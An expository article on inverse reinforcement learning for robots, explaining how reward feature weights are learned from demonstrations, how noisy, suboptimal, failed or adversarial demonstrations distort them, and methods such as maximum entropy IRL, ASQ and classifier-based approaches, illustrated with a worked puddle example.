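# Learning reward feature weights from demonstrations and excluding poor demonstrations as outliers

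## How demonstrations reveal what matters in a task, and how bad ones mislead

In learning from demonstration, a machine learns a task from recorded examples of someone doing it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch that infers the demonstrator's goals from these recordings. It produces a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation and action. In the most common form, that number is a weighted sum of measurable features of the task. Because the weights are learned from the recordings, poor demonstrations distort them, and many researchers work on identifying these demonstrations and reducing or removing their influence.

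*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour. This spares a designer from writing the reward function by hand, which is difficult even for someone who can do the task. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the exact trade-off, whereas showing someone how to drive is much easier.

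### Linear rewards and feature expectations

A demonstration, also called a trajectory and written τ, is one recorded run of the task: a sequence of states (where things stand) and actions (what the demonstrator does next). A feature is a measurable property of a state or action, such as distance to the nearest car. With the features collected in a vector φ and the reward weights in a vector θ, the linear reward is

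r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θₖφₖ(s, a).

A negative weight on "in collision" lowers the reward for collisions, and its size relative to the other weights determines how much speed or comfort to give up to avoid one. Assuming a linear reward is less restrictive than it looks, because the features can be as complicated as the designer likes. But the reward can depend only on the listed features.

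A run's feature total φ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ) is the sum of its features over all steps, usually with a discount γ below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The reward of the whole run is then θ·φ(τ). A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its feature expectation μ(π) is the average of φ(τ) over the runs it produces. Since the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected reward is θ·μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn the same expected reward under every θ, including the unknown true one.

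Nobody observes the demonstrator's feature expectation directly either. The learner estimates it from m demonstrations with a plain average:

μ̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ φ(τᵢ).

Most of the trouble with bad demonstrations enters through this average.

### Matching the demonstrator's features

Abbeel and Ng based a method on the equality above. If a policy's feature expectation μ(π) lies within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, μ_E, then for any θ of length at most 1 the two expected rewards differ by at most ε, because |θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε. The learner can therefore do about as well as the demonstrator without finding the true weights.

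The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectation. It then looks for the θ under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for that θ by ordinary reinforcement learning, adds it to the collection and repeats. At the end, a designer picks an acceptable policy by inspection, or the program mixes several so that their average features match the demonstrator's.

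The guarantee is relative to whoever supplied the data. Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations suffice for a given accuracy, and this number grows only slightly faster than the number of features. But this result covers only sampling error around the demonstrator's own average. If a fifth of the demonstrations are bad, collecting more from the same source gives a more precise estimate of an average that still includes bad demonstrations.

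In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, the learned weights directly followed the demonstrations. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, and the "nasty" style consisted of hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm produced a weight of −0.0767 on collisions from the nice run and +0.2340 from the nasty run. The controller learned from the nasty run scored slightly higher on the collision feature than the demonstration had (0.1332 against 0.1167). Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights themselves, though the weights make intuitive sense. The method could not have flagged the nasty run as a bad demonstration of driving, since it was a good demonstration of a different task.

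### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Demonstrations alone do not determine a unique set of reward weights. The standard example is setting every weight to zero, which makes all behaviour equally good and therefore any demonstration optimal. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant also leaves the best policy unchanged. A handful of demonstrations covers only a few of the situations in which two candidate rewards might favour different behaviour. And if two features always occur together in the data (say every muddy route is also a short one), the data constrain only their combined effect.

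Arora and Doshi recommend checking a learned reward by computing the policy it leads to and measuring how much less true reward that policy earns than the demonstrator's. They call this difference the inverse learning error. Comparing the learned reward values directly with the true ones is of little use, since quite different values can produce identical behaviour. Calculating the error requires knowing the true reward, so the method can rarely be used outside simulation.

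Feature matching is also ambiguous, because many policies share the same feature expectation. When the demonstrations are imperfect, often no single optimal policy matches them, so the learner has to mix several, and many mixtures match.

### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice with a principle from statistics: among all probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated features, take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the match requires. In a world where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has the form

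P(τ | θ) = exp(θ·φ(τ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72. (Where outcomes are partly random, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.)

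Fitting θ means making the recorded runs as probable as possible. The log-probability of one run is θ·φ(τᵢ) − log Z(θ). The derivative of the first term with respect to θ is φ(τᵢ), and the derivative of log Z(θ) works out to the average of φ(τ) under the model. Averaged over m demonstrations, the gradient is

∇L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ φ(τᵢ) − Σ_τ P(τ | θ) φ(τ),

or demonstrated feature expectation minus predicted feature expectation. If the demonstrators spent more time on fast roads than the current model predicts, the weight on fast roads goes up. The fit ends when the two sides agree, so the maximum entropy solution inherits Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

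The number of trajectories in the second sum grows exponentially with the length of the task, so Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them. For each state and action, a backward pass from the end states computes the total exponentiated reward of all the trajectories that can follow. Ratios of these totals give the probability of each action, and a forward pass from the start uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the predicted term of the gradient.

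The researchers tested the method on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network of over 300,000 segments and 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route by travel time and 75.3% for an earlier margin-based method. Before fitting, the researchers had discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy.

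A much smaller case shows the arithmetic. A robot has to cross a yard by one of two routes, which are alike in every respect except that one runs through a puddle. There is one feature, equal to 1 on the wet route and 0 on the dry one, so

P(wet | θ) = exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1).

Twenty people steer the robot across. Nineteen take the dry route and one takes the wet route, so the demonstrated feature expectation is 1/20, or 0.05. The gradient is zero when the predicted probability is also 0.05, which happens at θ = ln(1/19) = −2.94. The puddle is clearly something to avoid, but the single wet run keeps the estimate finite. With nineteen dry runs and no wet one, the likelihood would keep rising as θ fell towards minus infinity.

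### The noisily rational demonstrator

Behind these formulas stands a picture of the person giving the demonstrations: someone who usually chooses well, sometimes does not, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In its action-by-action form, this Boltzmann or noisily rational model gives the probability of action a in state s as

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking a. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches perfection.

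Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from a short list of axioms. The central axiom is that the relative preference between two actions should not depend on which other actions are available. This is reasonable for distinct actions but not for near-duplicates. If the yard has a second dry route nearly identical to the first, the model counts three options where a person sees two, and the same 19 dry runs and 1 wet one yield a puddle weight of ln(2/19) = −2.25.

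Pitis also points out that we can infer only the product of β and the scale of the reward from people's choices. Twenty careful people (β = 2) with a mild dislike of puddles (θ = −1.47) produce the same data as twenty less careful people (β = 1) who dislike them twice as much (θ = −2.94). This hardly matters for a single group of demonstrators, because multiplying all the reward weights by the same positive number doesn't change the robot's decisions. It matters much more when some demonstrators are more careful than others, because a single β is then wrong for nearly all of them and the error distorts the estimate of θ.

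Fixing one β for everybody is still the usual practice, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes for learning from human feedback in general. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that the standard approach to IRL assumes a single model of how people produce demonstrations and so treats all demonstrations as equally informative. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the effect of assuming the wrong β. It simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and trained the learner on each under all four assumed values, over 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. A mismatch between the true and assumed β can bias the learning signal or lose it. β explained more of the variance in the results as the number of demonstrations grew, so more data did not make the assumption matter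 less.

### Copying actions instead of inferring rewards

Behaviour cloning, the main alternative to IRL, does not learn a reward. It treats the demonstrator's recorded actions as correct and uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the action in each state. Much of the work on large robot datasets relies on it because it is simple and needs no list of features or repeated planning.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare behaviour cloning with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Behaviour cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection because the expert did, but this gives it little information about what to do at intersections the expert never visited. IRL can learn that the expert preferred roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs,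 and can apply that preference anywhere. Behaviour cloning also suffers from covariate shift, in which small errors carry the robot into states that the demonstrations did not cover, where it makes larger errors.

Bad demonstrations hurt both cloned policies and learned reward weights, but the damage to reward weights spreads further. In the yard, a cloned policy trained on the twenty runs takes the dry path 95% of the time, exactly as the maximum entropy model does, and each added wet run lowers that figure by the same amount in both. But the cloned policy has only learned what to do at one fork in one yard, so the damage is mostly limited to that fork. The robot uses θ at every puddle it meets, so a corrupted θ affects its choices at all of them.

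### Five kinds of bad demonstration

"Bad" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

| Kind | What goes wrong, with an example from the yard | Typical effect on the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | The demonstrator wants the right thing but slips at random: a thumb jerks the joystick and the robot rolls into the puddle. | Weights shrink towards zero, as if people cared less. |
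| Suboptimal | The run pursues the right goal but earns less reward than it could: the robot circles the yard twice before taking the dry route. | Features of the inefficiency, such as extra distance, look cheaper than they are. |
| Aimed at another goal | The run is competent, but for a different reward: someone drives through the water to wash the wheels. | The fit becomes a compromise that describes neither goal. |
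| Failed | The run does not achieve the task: the robot stalls halfway. | Features of the failure count as things the demonstrator sought. |
| Adversarial | The run is structurally wrong for the task, by mistake or on purpose: someone swaps the two route labels, or wants the robot wet. | Weights move in a consistent wrong direction and can change sign. |

Ziebart and colleagues designed the maximum entropy model for noisy and imperfect behaviour. It copes best with random slips, which it can treat as less probable trajectories. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) separates outright errors, such as pressing the wrong joystick button, from suboptimal choices, such as taking a longer path to the goal. It adds that people often cannot simply discard poor demonstrations and record new ones. Suboptimal choices are harder to average out than errors because people tend to be inefficient in the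 same direction, such as by taking paths that are too long.

Whether a deviant run belongs to the third kind depends on what the designer wants to learn. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, argue that variation between demonstrations often reflects several reward functions, particularly when the data come from many users, though researchers tend to treat it as noise around one. They add that the variation may also hint at a feature missing from the list. A designer who wants clean floors would exclude the wheel-washer as an outlier, but one who wants to predict what people do would model that behavior as a second set of preferences.

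Robotics projects discard failed runs more routinely than any others. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a paper on reward models for robots, argues that this is a mistake. In one of its examples, a robot lifts a lid and brings it to the table as instructed but knocks it into a bowl on the way, and all three reward models tested gave the run a high score. The paper attributes this to a shortage of failures in the training data. So a run that would skew the average if treated as an example to copy can still be useful as an example of what to avoid, provided someone has labeled it as one.

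The adversarial kind need not involve an adversary. Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver, filed by accident among the nice ones, would qualify.

### What a few wet runs do to the puddle weight

Adding five wet runs to the original twenty gives 19 dry runs and 6 wet ones, and moves the fitted weight from −2.94 to ln(6/19) = −1.15. Adding twenty wet runs instead gives 19 dry and 21 wet, and the weight becomes ln(21/19) = +0.10. The weight is now positive, so the learned reward slightly favors getting wet.

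In the middle case, with a weight of −1.15, the robot still picks the dry route when everything else is equal, so a test in the same yard would show nothing wrong. But the weight also determines how much farther the robot will travel to stay dry. If every ten metres of extra distance reduces the reward by one unit, the robot accepts a detour of up to 29 metres with the original weight but refuses one of 12 metres with the contaminated weight.

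The gradient shows why the fit has no defence against this. In

∇L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ φ(τᵢ) − Σ_τ P(τ | θ) φ(τ)

each demonstration appears once, in the first sum, with the coefficient 1/m. The coefficient is the same for a careful expert and for a saboteur, and it stays the same however improbable the run is under the current θ. In this sense every demonstration pulls equally hard on the average that the model has to match.

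If anything, an unusual run has more influence on the fit than a typical one. The gradient is also the mean of the differences φ(τᵢ) − E[φ], where E[φ] is the model's prediction. At the original fit the prediction is 0.05, so each dry run contributes −0.05 and the lone wet run contributes +0.95, which balances the other nineteen. A single bad run also changes θ most when the demonstrations show a strong preference almost unanimously. The first added wet run raises the puddle weight by 0.69, and the twentieth raises it by 0.05.

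The obvious fix is to replace 1/m with a separate demonstration weight wᵢ for each run, large for trustworthy runs and small or zero for the rest. Setting wᵢ to zero for only the added runs restores the puddle weight to −2.94. If the filter also removes the one original wet run, the puddle weight goes to minus infinity, and the robot would accept a detour of any length to avoid the puddle.

The weights wᵢ have to come from a score of each demonstration's quality. A common measure of such a score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random good demonstration above a random bad one. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. Scoring demonstrations by their agreement with the other runs identifies unusual runs, which are not necessarily bad. In the yard with 21 wet runs and 19 dry ones, this score would put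 the dry runs at the bottom even though they are the good ones, for an AUROC close to zero.

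## Finding the relevant features from how they vary across demonstrations

Giving each demonstration one weight assumes that its quality is the same throughout, but people often demonstrate one part of a task carefully and neglect another. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a 2026 paper by three MIT researchers, gives the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and pays little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. The robot can then learn from every run how to handle the cup, but almost nothing about how far to keep it from the laptop. Removing outliers would not help, because all the runs have the same weakness.

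The researchers' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), finds such gaps by measuring how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If people consistently keep the cup upright, its tilt is about the same in every run. If they ignore the laptop, the distance to it varies widely because it depends on whatever else they were doing.

In the yard example from the previous section, one of the original twenty runs went through the puddle, so the puddle feature has a sample variance of 0.05. Suppose ten of the twenty runs also brushed against a flower bed. The flower bed feature would then have a variance of 0.26, about five times as large. Either people do not mind touching the flower bed, or they were too busy avoiding the puddle to think about it.

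### Why high variance is ambiguous

The usual model of a noisily rational demonstrator has a single rationality β for the whole task. ASQ gives each feature j its own:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σⱼ βⱼ θⱼ φⱼ(τ)).

A large βⱼ means the demonstrator reliably acts on feature j, and a βⱼ of zero means the feature had no effect on the demonstration. Since βⱼ and θⱼ appear only as a product, a feature that varies widely across demonstrations may be irrelevant (θⱼ near zero) or important but neglected (βⱼ near zero), and more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases.

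Ordinary maximum entropy IRL in effect always treats a high-variance feature as irrelevant. If ten runs touch the flower bed and ten avoid it, the fitted weight is ln(10/10) = 0, and the robot would drive through the flowers to save a few centimetres. With ASQ, high variance instead prompts the robot to ask whether the feature matters.

### From variances to a question

A feature's variance alone is weak evidence of whether a demonstrator attended to it, because features such as distance in metres and angle of tilt naturally vary by different amounts. ASQ therefore simulates each feature's variance with and without attention. For every possible subset of the features, a simulated demonstrator optimises the features in the subset, ignores the rest and produces 20 runs. The program draws 10 of these at random, records the variances and repeats this 500 times. For each feature, it then fits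 one distribution to the variances from demonstrators who optimised that feature and another to those from demonstrators who ignored it.

The next step is to compare hypotheses about which features the real demonstrator neglected. For a candidate set H of neglected features, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | σ₁², …, σₖ²) ∝ P(H) · Πⱼ P(σⱼ² | oⱼ),

where σⱼ² is the observed variance of feature j, and oⱼ is 0 if H contains the feature and 1 otherwise. If the laptop variance is nine times as likely under neglect as under attention, and the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of neglect is 0.9. ASQ picks the set with the highest probability. Multiplying the terms assumes that the variances are independent once we know which features got attention. The researchers acknowledge that real features are often correlated.

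Irrelevant features, such as a coffee cup's distance from a fork, also vary widely because people ignore them when moving the cup. Asking about them would waste the person's time, and each extra feature doubles the number of candidate sets, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. So before looking at the variances, ASQ has a language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) rate each feature's relevance from a description of the task. ASQ instructs the model to answer 1 only if ignoring the feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and 0 in doubtful cases. This works for preferences that most people share, but ASQ would probably never ask someone about an unusual preference, such as keeping coffee away from the fruit bowl.

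The robot then names the neglected features and asks for a few more demonstrations that focus on them. ASQ fits a single θ to the initial runs (batch A) and the targeted ones (batch B), but with different rationalities. In batch A, β is low for the neglected features and high for the others, and in batch B it is the other way round. Differentiating the log-likelihood L with respect to one reward weight gives

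∂L/∂θⱼ = n_A β_Aⱼ (φ̄_Aⱼ − E_A[φⱼ]) + n_B β_Bⱼ (φ̄_Bⱼ − E_B[φⱼ]),

where n is the number of runs in a batch, φ̄ is the average feature total in those runs and E is the model's prediction. This is the familiar gap between demonstrated and predicted features, but how hard a run pulls now depends on the feature. The initial runs keep their full influence on the weight for tilt and have almost none on the weight for laptop distance. ASQ doesn't discard any demonstrations.

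### Tests in simulation and with people

The main simulation used a seven-jointed arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. The four relevant features were distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height above the table and tilt of the cup. A simulated demonstrator gave 10 runs that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five targeted runs. The researchers scored each learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest.

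With one neglected feature, ASQ recovered the reward faster than two baselines that asked about randomly chosen features, and came close to an oracle that knew which feature was neglected. With two neglected features, it still had an advantage, though the size depended on the pair. It also still performed well when the researchers added four irrelevant objects (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker). Neglecting a feature did not always do damage. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the reward was high from the start because care over the other three features also kept the cup low.

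These tests are favourable to ASQ because the simulated demonstrators follow the same model that generated the reference variances. In the user study, 12 people guided a real arm by hand, and the robot's explanation always named the correct feature, so the study did not test the detection step. The researchers compared this explanation with asking for demonstrations without context and with first showing people what the robot would currently do. The extra demonstrations changed the normalised reward by +0.021 with the explanation, −0.018 without context and −0.016 after people saw the robot's current behaviour.

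Most of that gain came from how the researchers weighted the demonstrations. When they fitted the explanation runs without the separate rationalities, the reward changed by −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the separate rationalities to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to focus on. That is reasonable, but it means the study is evidence for the explanation and the weighting together, and only weak evidence that explanations produce better demonstrations. Participants did not find the explanation condition less work. Five preferred it, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred no context.

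One result counts against the idea that attention reduces variance. When the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the person, the standard deviation of that distance across participants rose to 0.099, from 0.022 without context. Some participants had tried to stay as far away as possible, and others had tried to show a comfortable working distance. A variance test on these pooled runs could easily have dismissed distance as irrelevant, even though participants were concentrating on it. The test makes more sense for one demonstrator with a settled preference than for a group.

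The same team later replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used the diagnosis to edit the robot's beliefs about the reward weights. They kept what the demonstrations implied about well-demonstrated features, erased it for neglected features, and held the weights of irrelevant features near zero. The robot then chose the questions it expected to learn most from, which were mostly about the neglected features. Averaged over 20 simulated configurations, this earned 13.0% more reward after five questions than starting from the unedited beliefs. Holding the irrelevant weights near zero without erasing anything helped less, so much of the gain came from deleting misleading evidence about the neglected features.

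If the robot mistook a well-demonstrated feature for a neglected one, it deleted good evidence and did worse until the answers made up for the loss. In a study with 12 people, both the edited beliefs and an explanation of what to look for improved the learned reward, but Merker and colleagues again supplied the correct diagnosis. Choosing between trajectories was also much less physically demanding than guiding the arm. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 from the people who had given demonstrations in the earlier study.

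### Selecting features by correlation

ASQ needs a list of candidate features. In earlier work, *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) tried to build one automatically. They started with the variables that describe the state, such as positions and speeds, and added all their squares and pairwise products. Four state variables give 14 candidates. A policy that matches the demonstrator's averages on all the candidates also matches the mean and covariance of the states the demonstrator visited, because the covariance is E[ssᵀ] − E[s]E[s]ᵀ and those averages determine both terms.

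Using every candidate invites spurious correlations, so the method keeps only some of them. Under the maximum entropy model, more probable runs have higher reward, so a feature that helps predict a run's probability probably belongs in the reward. The selection works as follows:

1. Estimate how common each state is with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded state and adds them up.
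2. Multiply the densities of the states in a run to get the run's probability.
3. For each candidate feature, compute the correlation r between its total in a run and the run's log-probability, across all N runs.
4. Rank the candidates by F = (N − 2) r² / (1 − r²), keep the highest and fit their weights with maximum entropy IRL.

Baimukashev and colleagues tested this on three standard control problems: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging a two-link arm above a set height (Acrobot). The demonstrations were 100 to 200 runs by policies trained on the true reward. The table gives the average true reward earned by policies trained on each learned reward, where higher is better.

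| Features in the reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500.0 |
| Random candidates | −846.9 | 8.4 | −499.8 |
| Picked by hand | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500.0 |
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Selected automatically | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500.0 | −73.5 |

Selecting features made a large difference only on CartPole. On the other two tasks, using all the candidate features worked about as well, although the selected features matched the demonstrator's distribution of states more closely.

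This method uses variation in almost the opposite way to ASQ. A feature that the demonstrator holds constant correlates with nothing, so the ranking cannot select it, whereas ASQ would treat the constancy as a sign of careful attention. The method also depends on good behaviour being common in the data. In the yard with 21 wet runs and 19 dry ones, wet runs are more probable, so the selection would treat getting wet as part of the goal. The experiments could not reveal this problem because their demonstrators were expert policies.

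Later in 2024, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, extended the approach to simulated walking and running robots, still without human demonstrators. They added products of three variables and took the order of states into account when estimating a run's probability. They also mixed in deliberately poor runs, labelled as improbable, to provide a contrast with the expert data during feature selection. The resulting rewards had 10 to 20 terms and beat hand-picked features on all four robots. On one of them, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.78 with the true one. The robot ran faster when the coefficient of the forward-speed term was doubled and slower when it was halved.

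### When a good demonstration serves a missing feature

Feature selection cannot find a feature that is missing from the candidates. Suppose the one wet run among the original twenty came from someone steering around a dog asleep on the dry path. Without a feature for the dog, the run looks like a mistake, and an outlier filter would remove the only evidence that the robot should avoid dogs.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) produced this effect with a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their method estimates β together with the reward weights θ and uses β to measure confidence. It fixes the length of θ at 1 so that values of β are comparable. If every θ needs a low β to account for a demonstration, none of the rewards the robot can represent explains the demonstration well.

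The robot could represent three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. It received a computer-generated demonstration that was optimal for keeping a cup away from a person's body, which was not one of these features. The robot assigned this demonstration the lowest confidence values and did not clearly favour any of the possible rewards. It assigned moderately high confidence to an imperfect human demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table, a feature it could represent. A filter based on this score would therefore have dropped the optimal demonstration while keeping the imperfect one. One use the paper suggests for the score is discarding people's corrections to an assistive robot when the robot cannot explain them.

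More demonstrations did not help. When 12 people demonstrated keeping the cup away from their bodies, the robot's confidence was low for individual demonstrations and even lower for all 12 together. In another setup, some of the demonstrations that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop. This mistake is harder to catch than low confidence because the demonstration looks like a good example of a feature already in the robot's model.

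A robot can also respond to low confidence by asking a person to teach it the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had the robot do this whenever its confidence in a person's correction fell below a threshold. The person teaches the feature with feature traces, which are short movements from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions.

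A trace contains a lot of information because the feature should decrease at every step. A trace of 40 states gives 780 ordered pairs, and a small neural network learns a feature function φ that gives the earlier state of each pair the higher value. It does so by maximising

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

A second term in the training objective pushes all traces towards the same starting value and the same end value. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then updates that weight using the correction it could not explain.

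Tests on a real seven-jointed robot arm covered six features, including cup tilt, distance to a laptop and a person's personal space. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, reports that four traces were enough for simple features such as height above the table. More complicated ones, such as a penalty for passing between two objects, needed more. In three tasks with one feature missing, the rewards learned through traces were closer to the true reward than those of a neural network trained on full demonstrations, whatever the amount of data. The network received more recorded states, so the advantage came from the kind of data. In a simulator, 12 people new to the method taught features much closer to the experts' than to random ones. When people taught every feature from scratch, the method still usually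 beat the network, but the results were less clear with features taught by novices.

The participants knew which feature they were supposed to teach, but someone who has just pushed a robot's arm away may not be able to say why, or may have an abstract reason, such as comfort, that is hard to show in a single movement. Low confidence can also mean that the correction was clumsy. The method always treats low confidence as a sign of a missing feature, so it may ask someone to teach a feature that does not exist. That wastes a few minutes, whereas a filter that always treats low confidence as a sign of a poor correction can permanently lose a preference without anyone noticing.

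## Using a classifier to weight features and demonstrations

Reward learning uses classifiers, which are models that predict a label from measurements, in two ways. A behaviour classifier predicts what the demonstrator did, and its coefficients serve as the reward weights θ. A quality classifier predicts whether a piece of data came from a good demonstrator, and its output serves as the demonstration weight w. Logistic regression works for both, but only a quality classifier can help protect against bad demonstrations, because a behaviour classifier is fitted as if every recorded action were correct.

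### Reward weights from a classifier of actions

A linear classifier gives each possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of features, and picks the label with the highest score. A demonstrator who maximises a linear reward chooses actions in the same way. Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, built a method on this match. The value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as the expert would is

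Q(s, a) = θ·μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a].

Here μ(s, a) is the expert's feature expectation for runs that begin with that action. If a classifier uses μ(s, a) as its features and learns to pick the expert's actions, its coefficients are reward weights. Klein and colleagues trained it by minimising

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [maxₐ (θ·μ̂(sᵢ, a) + L(sᵢ, a)) − θ·μ̂(sᵢ, aᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

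where L is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. The loss on a step is zero only if the expert's action outscores every alternative by at least 1, and the last term keeps the weights small. Unlike most IRL methods, this one never has to compute the best policy for a candidate reward.

The method needs an estimate of μ. For the action the expert took, the program adds up the discounted features over the rest of the run. For actions the expert never tried, Klein and colleagues assumed that a wrong action only delays the expert's behaviour by one step, so μ̂(sᵢ, a) = γ μ̂(sᵢ, aᵢ). The gap between the scores of the expert's action and an untried action is then (1 − γ) θ·μ̂(sᵢ, aᵢ), so training can only move θ towards features that appear in the runs. If every feature is 0 or 1, no weight can be negative, and a state visited only in a bad run gets a small reward instead of a penalty.

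Klein and colleagues proved that the expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward if the classifier makes few errors and the estimate of μ is accurate. This excludes the all-zero reward, which fits any behaviour, because a classifier with θ = 0 chooses actions at random and is wrong 80% of the time when there are five actions. But the guarantee weakens quickly as errors increase. With γ = 0.9, the bound on the expert's suboptimality is at least 2γ/(1 − γ)² = 180 times the classification error, in units of the largest reward, while no two policies can differ in value by more than 2/(1 − γ) = 20. If bad actions keep the classifier's error above about 11%, the bound exceeds this maximum difference and no longer guarantees anything about the expert.

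The experiment used a simulated three-lane highway with 729 features, one for each combination of the car's position, its speed and the position of the nearest other car. With about ten recorded steps, the method did better than a plain action classifier did with 400. With about a hundred steps, it matched Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which had an exact model of the traffic and took roughly a hundred times as long to run. The expert always optimised the true reward, so the experiment did not test the effect of bad demonstrations.

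In the yard example, suppose the program knows the map, so that μ is 1 for the wet route and 0 for the dry one. Each dry run then adds max(0, 1 + θ) to the loss and each wet run adds max(0, 1 − θ). Ignoring the small λ term, 19 dry runs and 1 wet one give θ = −1. Five more wet runs leave θ at −1, whereas the maximum entropy weight moved from −2.94 to −1.15. With 21 wet runs against 19 dry ones, θ jumps to +1. The large-margin loss therefore behaves like a majority vote here, which makes it steadier than maximum entropy IRL while bad runs are a minority. However, the size of the weight depends on the margin the designer chose, so we can infer little from it about how long a detour is worth taking to stay dry.

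How much the feature expectations help depends on the task. *Boosted and Reward-regularized Classification for Apprenticeship Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2014) cites earlier comparisons in which plain action classifiers worked well when the reward was informative, and IRL worked better when rewards were sparse and the demonstrator had to plan ahead. The paper's own method learns a plain classifier score q(s, a), derives the reward it implies, q(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′), and penalises the absolute size of that reward. The penalty requires only a record of where each action led, so it can use steps from any run, including runs too poor to imitate. The score is a sum of decision trees, so the designer doesn't have to choose features, but there is no list of reward weights to inspect.

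### Logistic regression against a baseline

A behaviour classifier can also work on whole runs. Label the demonstrations 1, label a set of baseline runs 0, and fit

P(demonstration | τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·φ(τ) − b)).

The log-odds of the best possible classifier equal ln[p_demo(τ) / p_base(τ)] plus a constant that depends on the sizes of the two sets. If the baseline covers all trajectories evenly, p_base is constant, so p_demo(τ) is proportional to exp(θ·φ(τ)), which is the maximum entropy model.

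With a baseline of 10 dry and 10 wet runs in the yard, the odds that a run is a demonstration are 1 to 10 if it is wet and 19 to 10 if it is dry. The puddle coefficient is the difference in log-odds, ln(1/10) − ln(19/10) = ln(1/19) = −2.94. Adding five wet demonstrations changes it to ln(6/10) − ln(19/10) = −1.15. Both values are the same as before, so the classifier is just as sensitive to bad data.

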